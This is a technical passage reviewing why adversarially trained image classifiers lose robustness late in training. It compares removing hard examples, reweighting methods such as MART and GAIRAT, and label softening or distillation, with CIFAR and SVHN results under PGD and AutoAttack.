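The random removals rule out the smaller training set as the explanation. Wrong labels are also an unlikely explanation. If the roughly 400 mislabeled images caused the decline, it should have disappeared long before the removals reached 15,000 images. Dong, Liu and Shang looked through the hardest images and concluded that they were not simply mislabeled.

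TRADES needed more removals than PGD-AT to end the decline, which is harder to explain. Dong, Liu and Shang suggest that TRADES already puts less pressure on the network to fit hard images, since its robustness term doesn't use the labels, and that this resembles removing some of those images. If so, TRADES should have needed fewer removals.

Lee and colleagues removed only the hardest 5,000 images, and the decline seems to have shrunk without disappearing. The table combines two of their CIFAR-10 experiments, both tested with Adaptive Auto Attack:

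| Training | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, all images | 51.80% | 46.07% | 5.7 |
| PGD-AT, hardest 10% removed | 52.56% | 48.81% | 3.8 |
| TRADES, all images | 54.08% | 46.69% | 7.4 |
| TRADES, hardest 10% removed | 54.64% | 48.78% | 5.9 |

Removal added 2.7 points to PGD-AT's final accuracy, with only 0.8 from a higher peak and the rest from a smaller decline. This split is approximate because the best and final figures come from different runs. The networks in the first column trained on the hard images until epoch 90, while those in the second never trained on them.

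Early stopping on all the images still gave better results (51.80%) than removing a tenth of them and training to the end (48.81%).

### Robust accuracy at the best checkpoint

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues removed 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, a fifth of the training set, and compared the hardest with the easiest:

| Images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
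| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest 10,000 training images let the network classify 156 more of the 10,000 test images correctly under attack, but 249 fewer without one. Removing the hardest 5,000 raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points and lowered clean accuracy by the same amount. Removing the next 5,000 raised robust accuracy by another 0.8 points but lowered clean accuracy by 1.7. Once removal exceeded 20% of the training set, robust accuracy began to fall as well.

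Dong, Liu and Shang found that they could remove even more hard images from a ResNet-18's training set. With PGD-AT and early stopping, robust accuracy fell by less than a percentage point when they removed up to the hardest 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, but it fell rapidly when they removed images at random. On CIFAR-10, a network trained without the hardest 30% of images therefore had no decline, and its peak was close to that of a network trained on all the images.

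Results on other datasets are less consistent. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when Lee and colleagues removed the hardest 10% of images. STL-10 is a ten-class dataset with only 5,000 labeled training images.

| Dataset and budget | PGD-AT, robust | PGD-AT, clean | TRADES, robust | TRADES, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | +0.76 | −0.75 | +0.56 | −1.59 |
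| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | +0.69 | −0.60 | +0.96 | −0.17 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | +5.67 | −0.28 | +0.33 | −0.30 |
| STL-10, 8/255 | +0.03 | −0.20 | +1.75 | −1.01 |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | +0.68 | −0.54 | −0.18 | −1.24 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | −0.34 | −1.22 | −0.60 | −1.24 |

Most of the gains in robust accuracy are below one point, and Lee and colleagues don't report how much they vary between runs. The pattern across perturbation budgets is more convincing, since the gains turn into losses at smaller budgets with both PGD-AT and TRADES. At a budget of 2/255, few images are probably too hard to learn, so removal mostly discards useful data.

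The large gain on SVHN may reflect a poor baseline. PGD-AT reached only 35.20% before the hard examples were removed and 40.87% afterward. Dong and colleagues reached 46.61% on SVHN with ordinary PGD-AT and a smaller network, at the same budget and under AutoAttack.

### Class balance and network size

The gains on CIFAR-10 depend on which classes lose images. When Lee and colleagues removed the hardest 500 images from each class instead of the hardest 5,000 overall, TRADES reached 54.22%, barely above its 54.08% on the full dataset. With three other difficulty scores, class-balanced removal did no better than the full dataset.

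Part of the gain may therefore come from changing the mix of classes. The hardest images are mostly animals, and a network trained on fewer cats and dogs may misclassify fewer attacked ships as animals. That would raise overall accuracy while lowering it on animals. Accuracy by class could confirm this, but Lee and colleagues report it only for their own label-softening method. The memorization hypothesis also predicts a smaller gain from balanced removal, which keeps some very hard cats and removes ships that aren't especially hard.

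The effect of removing hard examples also depends on network size. Dong, Liu and Shang removed the hardest 20% of images and trained WideResNets of increasing depth at a perturbation budget of 12/255. The gain in robust accuracy shrank as the networks got deeper, and for the 34-layer network, removing the images lowered robust accuracy. This fits Lee and Chung's finding that there are far fewer training images that every WideResNet fails on than images that every ResNet-18 fails on. A large network can apparently learn something useful from images that a small one can only memorize.

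Rice and colleagues found that wider networks also lose robustness late in training, so images that raise a large network's peak robustness may still contribute to its later decline.

### Adding images from easiest to hardest

Liu and colleagues started with the easiest 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, which produced no decline, and added harder ones 10,000 at a time until they reached the full training set. The added images improved robust accuracy, but only with early stopping. The researchers concluded that simply removing hard images isn't the best choice, because a network can benefit from them if training uses them adaptively.

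This result agrees with the other experiments on the decline, but it's harder to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' finding that removing the last 10,000 images raises the peak. One difference is that Liu and colleagues kept the classes balanced, a step that removed most of the gain in the TRADES experiment. Another is that their learning curves appear to measure robustness with PGD, which can hide the benefit of removal.

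In five repeated runs, Dong, Liu and Shang found that the measured effect of removing hard examples depended on the test attack. Under PGD, even with 1,000 steps, networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 appeared about 2 points more robust than networks trained without the hardest 20%. There was no clear difference under two attacks that don't use gradients, and under AutoAttack the networks trained on everything could be slightly worse. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues removed the hardest tenth of CIFAR-10, PGD-AT's accuracy fell from 56.44% to 56.18% under PGD but rose under their stronger attack.

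Dong, Liu and Shang's suggested explanation is that hard images lie close to the decision boundary, so the allowed perturbations of images from different classes may overlap. Fitting them all could bend the loss surface so much that the worst perturbation is hard to find with PGD. They don't test this directly, but the reversal is still a good reason to discount pruning results that rely only on PGD.

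### Filtering images during training

Co-teaching filters images while the network trains, without fixing a list in advance. Dong and colleagues compared it on CIFAR-10 with self-adaptive training and temporal ensembling, which keep every image but soften its target or discourage overconfident predictions:

| Method | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final | PGD-10, best | PGD-10, final | Clean, final |
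|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 47.74% | 41.84% | 52.64% | 44.92% | 84.82% |
| Co-teaching | 49.60% | 48.49% | 51.27% | 50.52% | 82.22% |
| Self-adaptive training | 50.21% | 49.73% | 53.81% | 53.31% | 81.86% |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.59% | 49.62% | 55.79% | 54.83% | 82.79% |

Under AutoAttack, co-teaching had a much smaller gap than PGD-AT and a peak 1.9 points higher. Under PGD-10, its peak was lower than PGD-AT's. The pruning experiments showed the same reversal between the two attacks.

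Co-teaching's gap was about as small as temporal ensembling's, but its robust accuracy was about a point lower at both checkpoints. Dong and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the training data that filtering discards. That is plausible, since adversarial training needs a lot of data. But the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because temporal ensembling also restrains confidence on easy images, which co-teaching doesn't do.

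### Why clean accuracy falls

Clean accuracy fell in all twelve comparisons in which Lee and colleagues removed a tenth of the training images. Feldman's argument predicts this loss, because a network that isn't trained on an unusual image can't use it to recognize similar test images.

Xu and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-100 by testing typical and atypical images separately. They compared two checkpoints of a ResNet-18 trained with PGD-AT on the full dataset, the one with the best robust accuracy and the one with the best clean accuracy, which came near the end of training:

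| Test images | Clean, most robust checkpoint | Clean, late checkpoint | Robust, most robust checkpoint | Robust, late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 56.9% | 57.8% | 27.4% | 21.9% |
| Typical | 90.6% | 88.3% | 59.0% | 51.0% |
| Atypical | 29.5% | 40.1% | 7.7% | 8.3% |

Between the two checkpoints, clean accuracy on atypical images rose by more than 10 points, while robust accuracy on typical images fell by 8 points. Overall clean accuracy barely changed, so it doesn't reflect the gain on atypical images or the loss on typical ones. Stopping early or removing atypical images from the training set loses much of the gain on atypical images.

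Removing all atypical images should do more harm on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, because it deletes a much larger share of the training data. By the threshold that Xu and colleagues use, a little over 10% of the training images are atypical in CIFAR-10, compared with more than 40% in CIFAR-100 and more than 50% in Tiny ImageNet.

Hard images also account for much of the difference in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training. Dong, Liu and Shang found that this difference shrank as they removed more hard images. With only the easiest tenth left, the two kinds of training gave similar clean accuracy on all three datasets, and PGD-AT was slightly better than standard training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Standard training seems to benefit from hard images in a way that adversarial training mostly can't, so they present removal as a way to study adversarial training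 and don't recommend it as a training method.

### Which atypical images do the harm?

If only some atypical images reduce robustness, removing just those should do less harm than removing them all. Xu and colleagues propose that the harmful ones resemble another class. Their example is a CIFAR-100 plate that looks a lot like an apple. A network that memorizes its round shape and color as signs of a plate will have trouble with real apples. An unusual plate that resembles nothing else in the dataset wouldn't cause this confusion, and could help the network recognize similar plates.

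As a check, they measured how far apart a network places typical images of different classes in its last layer before the output. In a ResNet-18, the average cosine distance was 0.66 after training without atypical images, 0.62 with a fifth of them and 0.59 with all of them. Their printed formula gives cosine *similarity*, for which lower values would mean the classes are farther apart, so they presumably subtracted it from one. The classes seem to move closer together as the network fits more atypical images. But the measurement doesn't separate plates that look like apples from other unusual plates, so we can't tell which of them are responsible.

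Some of the harmful images may have wrong labels. Xu and colleagues assume that CIFAR-100 has few or no label errors, but Northcutt and colleagues audited its test labels and found errors in almost 6% of them. A photograph of an apple labeled "plate" would also have a high memorization score and strongly resemble another class.

To use the distinction in training, Xu and colleagues score each perturbed image $x'$ by the highest probability that the network gives to any wrong class:

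$$q(x') = \max_{t\neq y} F_t(x')$$

Here $F_t(x')$ is the predicted probability of class $t$, and $y$ is the image's label. Benign adversarial training (BAT) multiplies the loss of an atypical image by $e^{-\alpha q(x')}$ while the network misclassifies it. With $\alpha=2$, such an image counts about a fifth as much as usual if the network gives it an 80% probability of being an apple. BAT also adds a second loss term that pushes typical images of different classes apart.

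On CIFAR-100 with $\alpha=1$, BAT reached 59.5% clean accuracy and 24.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 56.9% and 23.6% for the most robust PGD-AT checkpoint. On atypical test images, BAT's clean accuracy was 36.3% and that checkpoint's was 29.5%, so BAT kept a large part of the accuracy that early stopping loses on these images. BAT's learning curves also show no marked loss of robustness late in training.

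The lower weights don't account for all of the improvement. Xu and colleagues added the second loss term because, with the weights alone, performance on typical test images still fell as training went on. It even fell slightly when they left every atypical image out of the training set. However, they identified atypical images by their memorization scores in *standard* training, so some of the images they kept may still have been hard under attack.

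## Does changing the weight of hard examples stop the decline?

Giving hard images less weight during training seems to improve robustness slightly under AutoAttack, but there is little reliable evidence on whether it stops robustness from declining late in training. Giving them more weight has produced larger gains under PGD, but in at least one well-known case those gains came from a weakness in the attack.

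Lee and colleagues point out that the number of hard images worth removing depends on the dataset and the perturbation budget, so no single cutoff works everywhere. Reweighting avoids this problem because a weight can vary gradually from one image to the next.

### Extra weight on misclassified images

Misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART), which Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, puts extra weight on images that the network gets wrong even without an attack. For an image $x$ with label $y$ and perturbed version $x'$, the loss is

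$$-\log p_y(x') - \log\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(x')\Big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. The first term is the usual cross-entropy, and the second penalizes confidence in the strongest wrong class. The third is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) term like the one in TRADES. Its weight, $1-p_y(x)$, is 0.9 if the network gives the label of the clean image a probability of 10%, and 0.1 if it gives the label 90%.

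This weight applies only to the KL term. For a truck labeled "ship", that term trains the network to give the perturbed image the same answer as the clean one, which may well be "truck". The first two terms are what train the network to fit the wrong label, and the weight doesn't affect them, so MART is a poor test of the memorization hypothesis.

Wang, Zou and colleagues based MART on an experiment with a small CIFAR-10 network. They took the 13% of training images that the network misclassified and an equal number that it classified correctly, then retrained it without perturbing one of the two groups. Robust test accuracy fell sharply when the misclassified images were left unperturbed, but only slightly when the correctly classified ones were.

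When Lee and colleagues removed the hardest 10% or 20% of images, robust accuracy rose, so robustness doesn't seem to depend on hard images. Training on clean versions of hard images may harm robustness because the network can fit them using non-robust features.

MART's results for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 look good. CW is a version of PGD that replaces cross-entropy with a loss based on the difference between the output for the correct class and the output for the wrong class with the highest output.

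| Method | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, final | PGD-100, best | PGD-100, final | CW, best | CW, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 52.68% | 49.31% | 51.55% | 49.03% | 50.73% | 48.47% |
| TRADES | 56.40% | 53.16% | 55.68% | 51.27% | 51.98% | 51.12% |
| MART | 58.56% | 57.39% | 57.88% | 55.04% | 54.58% | 54.53% |

MART has the highest accuracy in every column, but its best-to-last gap ranges from 0.05 points under CW to 2.8 under PGD-100, where PGD-AT's gap is 2.5. The paper has no AutoAttack results.

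When Wang, Zou and colleagues removed parts of MART's loss, they found that the weight $1-p_y(x)$, which emphasizes misclassified images, improved robustness throughout training, while the KL term helped reduce overfitting after epoch 80. So MART seems to limit the decline through the KL term rather than the weight.

### Extra weight on easily attacked images

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) puts more emphasis on fitting the labels of hard images. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), who introduced it in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, count the number of PGD steps $\kappa$, out of a maximum of $K$, that it takes to make the network misclassify an image. They multiply the image's loss by

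$$\omega = \frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

and divide by the sum of the weights in the batch. Here $\lambda$ controls how many steps an image must withstand before its weight drops. With $K=10$ and $\lambda=-1$, the weight before this division is almost 1 for an image that the network misclassifies without an attack, 0.5 if the attack takes four steps, and 0.12 if it takes five. For an image that holds out for all ten steps, it is about 0.000006. All images have equal weight during an initial period, often until the first learning-rate drop.

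Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argue that networks have too little capacity to fit every perturbed image. After the learning rate drops, the network withstands attacks on more and more training images, and they think robust overfitting occurs because these images outweigh the few that attacks still fool. Their method, GAIRAT, therefore gives more weight to images that are easier to attack. If memorization causes the decline, GAIRAT should make it worse, because a truck labeled "ship" has nearly the maximum weight until the network starts to fit it.

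In their tests, GAIRAT clearly beat PGD-AT. The table shows results for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10. PGD+ takes 40 steps from each of five random starting points.

| Method | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, final | PGD+, best | PGD+, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 51.96% | 46.73% | 51.28% | 46.08% |
| GAIRAT | 57.81% | 53.76% | 55.61% | 50.32% |

Even by these numbers, GAIRAT didn't stop the decline. Its gap was 4.1 points under PGD-20, compared with 5.2 for PGD-AT, and the two gaps were about equal under PGD+. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues mention in an appendix that both methods fell to around 40% under CW on a ResNet-18.

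Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, found that GAIRAT's advantage disappears under a slightly different attack. They retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 and multiplied the network's outputs by 10 before computing the loss that PGD maximizes. Accuracy fell from 53.76% to 43.89% under PGD-20 and from 50.32% to 43.27% under PGD+. Multiplying the outputs made the attack weaker against PGD-AT, so PGD-AT's lowest accuracy was still the 46.08% from ordinary PGD+. GAIRAT's lowest accuracy was therefore almost 3 points below PGD-AT's.

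Hitaj and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack on this network. They cite an AutoAttack accuracy of 59% for a version of GAIRAT trained on additional images, so that figure is hard to compare with the others.

### How reweighting can mislead an attack

Croce and Hein got PGD to work on an overconfident network by dividing its outputs. GAIRAT seems to have the opposite problem, because multiplying its outputs makes the attack stronger. Hitaj and colleagues suggest that this works by strengthening the gradient. That can't be the full explanation, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so the gradient's size doesn't matter unless it rounds to zero.

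The scale of the outputs also affects the direction of the attack. If $z_k$ is the network's output for class $k$, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k\neq y} p_k\,\big(\nabla_x z_k-\nabla_x z_y\big)$$

The attack pushes the image toward each wrong class in proportion to that class's probability. When the outputs are close together, the wrong classes have similar probabilities, so the attack pushes toward all of them at once. Suppose the output is 1.0 for the correct class, 0.8 for the strongest wrong class, and 0.4 for each of the other eight. The strongest wrong class has only 16% of the wrong classes' total probability. Multiplying the outputs by 10 raises its share to 87%, and the attack concentrates on the class that is easiest to reach.

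GAIRAT probably keeps outputs close together by giving almost no weight to images that withstand the attack. Ordinary training keeps reducing the loss on such images by pushing their outputs further apart, but GAIRAT removes most of this pressure. The loss-scaling version of MLCAT, which also alters the loss on well-fitted images, likewise did well under PGD-20 and badly under AutoAttack.

### Less weight on images with a low true-class probability

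Liu and colleagues did the reverse of GAIRAT and weighted each perturbed image by the probability that the network gives to its label:

$$w_i = \frac{p_{y_i}(x'_i)}{\sum_j p_{y_j}(x'_j)}$$

The sum runs over the images in the batch. For a batch of three images with true-class probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the weights are 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07. If the weights act as fixed multipliers, each image's usual push of $1-p$ toward its label is multiplied by its weight:

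| True-class probability | Weight | Push with equal weights | Push with probability weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

With equal weights, the hardest image supplies 60% of the total push. With probability weights, it supplies 21%, the same as the easiest image, and the image of medium difficulty supplies the most.

The rule slows the fitting of hard images but doesn't prevent it. If the network gradually raises the probability of the label "ship" for the mislabeled truck from 0.1 to 0.5, the truck's influence on training almost triples. A weight based on the image's history before the learning rate dropped wouldn't have this weakness.

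Liu and colleagues added the weights to ATTA, a fast form of adversarial training that starts each epoch's attack on an image from the perturbation saved in the previous epoch. They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 for 38 epochs. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.15%, compared with 44.48% for ATTA without the weights. The 44.48% figure comes from a public leaderboard, so small differences in training could account for part of the 1.7-point gain. Training curves show less overfitting with the weights, although the run ended only eight epochs after the first learning-rate drop.

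They also used the weights to fine-tune robust networks on additional data. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and a ResNet-18 on SVHN at 0.02, or about 5/255. The KL term is again similar to the one in TRADES.

| Fine-tuning | CIFAR-10, 1 epoch | CIFAR-10, 5 epochs | SVHN, 1 epoch | SVHN, 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.11% | 55.49% | 70.81% | 72.18% |
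| With weights | 54.69% | 56.41% | 70.83% | 72.72% |
| With KL term | 54.73% | 56.55% | 72.29% | 73.17% |
| With weights and KL term | 54.69% | 56.99% | 72.53% | 73.35% |

Before fine-tuning, the networks had accuracies of 52.01% on CIFAR-10 and 67.77% on SVHN. Adding the weights alone raised accuracy by 0.02 to 0.92 points over ordinary fine-tuning. With the KL term included, the weights added at most 0.44 points and made no real difference in the one-epoch CIFAR-10 run. The KL term alone did better than the weights alone in all four settings.

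Liu and colleagues stopped at five epochs because ordinary fine-tuning started to perform worse after that, so their results show a slightly higher peak but don't measure the decline.

### Weaker attacks on hard images

Training can also put less emphasis on hard images by weakening the attack on them. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) gives every training image its own perturbation budget. After a short warm-up, the method raises an image's budget if the network withstands an attack slightly larger than the previous budget, and lowers it if the network fails even at the previous budget. The network trains on the clean version of any image that it misclassifies without an attack.

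Balaji and colleagues object to a uniform perturbation budget because it can require a model to keep an image's original label even when the perturbed image looks like another class. In one of their examples, the allowed perturbations can make a photograph of a bird look like a deer. Many of the images with small budgets were ambiguous, and a perturbation of 16/255 visibly changed their class.

Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.884 between an image's budget and its difficulty score. They interpret this to mean that harder images get smaller budgets, which makes sense only if a higher score again means an easier image. A strong correlation is unsurprising, since both measures depend on how well the network withstands attacks on the image.

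On CIFAR-10, individual budgets mainly improved clean accuracy. A ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 83.20% to 87.26% on clean images but fell from 42.36% to 41.16% under a 1,000-step PGD attack. A WideResNet gained 4.5 points on clean images and 1.7 under the same attack, but lost 4.6 points on images perturbed to fool a separately trained copy. Direct PGD attacks could therefore be overestimating the WideResNet's robustness. Balaji and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced the following year.

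Training with smaller budgets can make a model less robust to larger attacks. On ImageNet, their ResNet-50 was 10.6 points more accurate than the ordinary adversarial training baseline under attacks of 4/255, but 13.1 points less accurate at 16/255, the budget used to train the baseline.

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduces friendly adversarial training, which uses the same perturbation budget for every image but can stop each attack early. PGD ends as soon as the network misclassifies the image, or up to $\tau$ steps later. A hard image may get only one or two steps, while an easy one gets the full ten. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that full-strength attacks move images into regions occupied by other classes, which makes them very difficult to fit.

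Zhang, Zhu and colleagues included this method in their WideResNet comparison. Its accuracy under PGD+ fell only from 46.14% to 45.80%, but the drop was small because the peak was low. PGD-AT peaked at 51.28% and still finished slightly higher, at 46.08%. A separate test on a ResNet-18 showed no robust overfitting when $\tau$ stayed small and a slight decline when it rose to 6. They attribute this to the model learning robustness more slowly, which would also explain the method's low peak.

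### Easy images and robustness

Ge and colleagues tried to reconcile these conflicting methods by separating two weights in TRADES, one for fitting labels and one for keeping outputs stable under attack. They call the images with the lowest running average of true-class probability *accuracy-crucial* and those with the highest *robustness-crucial*.

Changing the label weight affected robust overfitting mainly through the hard images. The stability weight, normally 6, was also changed after the first learning-rate drop. Lowering it to 4 on the hardest 30% of images gained more clean accuracy for each point of robustness lost than lowering it to 1 on the easiest 30%. Raising it worked better on the easy images, where a weight of 18 improved robustness with a smaller loss of clean accuracy than a weight of 8 did on the hard ones.

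Their method therefore ranks the $M$ training images from hardest to easiest and increases the weight evenly with rank $r_i$:

$$\lambda_i = \lambda_{\min} + \frac{\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min}}{M-1}\,(r_i-1)$$

With $\lambda_{\min}=1$, raising $\lambda_{\max}$ from 10 to 20 reduced the late decline in PGD-20 accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It also raised the average weight from 5.5 to 10.5, so part of the improvement may come from a stronger stability term overall rather than from how the weight is distributed between easy and hard images.

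Ge and colleagues also found that robust overfitting was worse with MART and GAIRAT than with TRADES, and milder with friendly adversarial training. MART and GAIRAT put more emphasis than TRADES on the robustness of hard images, while friendly adversarial training puts less. The MART result conflicts with the small gaps that Wang, Zou and colleagues reported for MART under PGD-20 and CW.

Ge and colleagues gave hard images smaller attack steps instead of smaller weights in single-step training, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, this raised the robust accuracy of the GradAlign method from 38.41% to 40.58%. With a simpler method, FastAT, robust accuracy fell from 38.94% to 37.27%, while clean accuracy rose by 13 points. They tuned the step sizes to match the original method on either clean or robust accuracy, so the two results partly reflect different choices about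 what to improve.

### How large is the effect?

Under AutoAttack, giving hard images less weight typically improves robustness by less than 2 points, and sometimes not at all. Removing the hardest tenth of CIFAR-10, which amounts to giving those images zero weight, had a similarly small effect on peak robustness. Both effects are much smaller than PGD-AT's late decline of about 6 points. None of the AutoAttack figures for reweighting compares the best checkpoint with the final one, so the claim that lower weights stop the decline still depends on training curves.

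Training can also avoid the decline without weighting images by difficulty. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes BETA-AT, a form of adversarial training in which the attacker and the network optimize different objectives. The best and last checkpoints of BETA-AT perform similarly.

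## Does softening or replacing labels stop the decline?

Soft labels can nearly stop the late decline in robust accuracy if they come from a network's own predictions. Smoothing every label by the same amount narrows the best-to-last gap by only about a fifth. Unlike pruning, softening keeps every image in the training set, so it tests whether the harm comes from the hard images themselves or from their labels.

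### The same smoothing for every label

Label smoothing takes a share $r$ of the probability away from the one-hot label $y$ and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes:

$$\tilde{y} = (1-r)\,y + \frac{r}{K}\,\mathbf{1}$$

With ten classes and $r=0.1$, the labeled class has a target probability of 91% and every other class has 1%. Raising confidence above 91% no longer lowers the loss. But a truck labeled "ship" still has a target of 91% for "ship", so the network still has to memorize it.

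Dong and colleagues compared uniform smoothing with several other methods, using PGD-AT and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Method | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final | Gap | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | 47.74% | 41.84% | 5.90 | 84.82% |
| Uniform smoothing | 49.02% | 44.39% | 4.63 | 85.16% |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.59% | 49.62% | 0.97 | 82.79% |
| Self-adaptive training | 50.21% | 49.73% | 0.48 | 81.86% |
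| Distillation with weight averaging | 50.42% | 49.83% | 0.59 | 85.26% |

The last three methods use network predictions as targets, and even their final checkpoints are more robust than the best checkpoint with one-hot labels. They beat early stopping, whereas removing the hardest tenth of the images did not. Distillation with weight averaging also averages the network's parameters over the course of training, so its small gap can't be credited to the labels alone.

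*Soften to Defend* attributes the weakness of uniform smoothing to giving every wrong class the same probability, even though a blurred image that looks like a cat is far more likely to be a dog than a plane. The paper measures memorization by how much information about the labels the network stores in its parameters, and proves that mixing one-hot labels with a uniform distribution can reduce this amount. But the theorem only guarantees that some mixing ratio has this effect, and completely uniform labels would satisfy it trivially because they contain nothing to memorize.

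### Targets from past predictions

Temporal ensembling keeps a running average $p_i$ of the network's predictions for each clean training image $x_i$ and updates it once per epoch:

$$p_i \leftarrow \eta\,p_i + (1-\eta)\,f_\theta(x_i)$$

The training loss then penalizes predictions on the perturbed image $x'_i$ that differ from this average:

$$L(f_\theta(x'_i),\,y_i) + w\,\lVert f_\theta(x'_i)-\hat{p}_i\rVert_2^2$$

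Here $\hat{p}_i$ is the average, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to one. Dong and colleagues set $\eta=0.9$ and gradually raised $w$ to 30. The one-hot label stays in the loss, but the penalty increases the loss when the network's prediction for an image changes quickly.

In a simplified case with two classes, suppose the running average gives the label a probability of 30%. With $w=30$, the loss is lowest when the network predicts about 33%, whereas without the penalty it would be lowest at 100%. The average then moves slightly toward the new prediction, so the prediction that minimizes the loss is a little higher in the next epoch. If the network reaches the minimum in every epoch, and its clean and perturbed predictions agree, the probability climbs to only about 50% in 100 epochs. So temporal ensembling greatly slows memorization but doesn't rule it out.

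On SVHN, temporal ensembling cut PGD-AT's gap under AutoAttack from 8.4 points to 0.8. With TRADES on the same dataset, the gap was already small and hardly changed (1.5 to 1.3 points). Robust accuracy still rose by about 11 points at both checkpoints, so the method evidently does more than prevent a late decline.

Self-adaptive training goes further and replaces the label. Its target $t_i$ starts as the one-hot label and moves toward the network's current prediction $q_i$ at each update:

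$$t_i \leftarrow \alpha\,t_i + (1-\alpha)\,q_i$$

If $\alpha=0.9$, the original label makes up 35% of the target after ten updates and about 0.5% after fifty. If the network keeps classifying the mislabeled truck as a truck, the target eventually becomes "truck". The same process can erase a correct label, for example if the network keeps mistaking an unusual ostrich for a deer. This may be one reason self-adaptive training ended with clean accuracy 3 points lower than ordinary PGD-AT.

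Liu and colleagues argue that methods of this kind work because they implicitly avoid fitting hard perturbed images. Their version, adaptive targets, mixes the moving average with the one-hot label. They tested it only in fast adversarial training and in fine-tuning on additional data. Lee and colleagues therefore later ran Liu's code with ordinary PGD-AT and a WideResNet. Peak accuracy under Adaptive Auto Attack rose from 51.81% to 52.87%, close to the 52.94% reached with self-adaptive training.

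Self-Guided Label Refinement, the method that *Soften to Defend* proposes, also keeps part of the original label. It averages predictions on both the clean image and its perturbed version:

$$\tilde{p}_t = \alpha\,\tilde{p}_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\big[\lambda f(x)+(1-\lambda)f(x')\big],\qquad \tilde{y}_t = r\,\tilde{p}_t + (1-r)\,y$$

The averaging is meant to preserve the better-calibrated predictions from the middle of training, before the network becomes overconfident. The paper reports robust accuracy of up to 56.4% and a generalization gap of 0.4%. It describes that gap as the difference between training and test accuracy, so it isn't directly comparable with the best-to-last gaps in the table.

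### Labels from a robust network

In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang take the targets from a second network, which they train in advance with ordinary adversarial training. They call these targets rectified model probabilities. If $z_j$ is the second network's output for class $j$ on the perturbed image, the target is

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda\,f(x';T) + (1-\lambda)\,y,\qquad f(x';T)_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

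A temperature $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and $\lambda$ is the share of the target that comes from the network. Earlier work on distillation used $T=2$ and $\lambda=0.5$. Dong, Liu and Shang instead chose the values that gave the lowest cross-entropy on perturbed validation images, which were $T=1.47$ and $\lambda=0.8$ on CIFAR-10.

The fixed and fitted settings can produce quite different targets. Suppose the teacher gives a perturbed image of a cat probabilities of 30% for cat, 60% for dog and 10% for deer. The fixed settings turn this into 67% for cat and 24% for dog. The fitted settings give 46% for cat and 42% for dog, so the student is no longer trained to make a confident prediction on an image that the teacher misclassified.

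The fitted settings almost eliminated the decline under AutoAttack on three datasets. The table gives the best and final accuracies of a PreAct ResNet-18:

| Dataset | One-hot labels | Fixed settings | Fitted settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35% → 41.42% | 48.76% → 46.33% | 49.05% → 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79% → 19.75% | 25.77% → 23.58% | 26.36% → 26.24% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 17.20% → 15.40% | 17.86% → 17.18% | 18.29% → 18.39% |

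These runs lasted 160 epochs on the CIFAR datasets, compared with 200 for temporal ensembling and self-adaptive training above, and their one-hot baseline is slightly lower. It is therefore fairest to compare each method with its own baseline.

Dong, Liu and Shang support their method by proving that some temperature, and some mixing ratio, will leave the network's probabilities at least as close to the true ones as before. Both theorems are trivial as stated, because changing nothing ($T=1$ and $\lambda=1$) satisfies them. The proof of the first theorem contains a more useful result. If the network picks the class that is truly most likely, some temperature makes its probabilities at least as accurate as the one-hot label.

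That temperature could differ for every image, but the method uses one value for the whole dataset. To check whether this matters, they built a synthetic dataset by blending pairs of CIFAR-10 images, so the true proportions were known. The best temperatures for correctly classified images mostly fell between 0.5 and 1.5. They acknowledge that the fitting improves the labels over the training set as a whole, not image by image.

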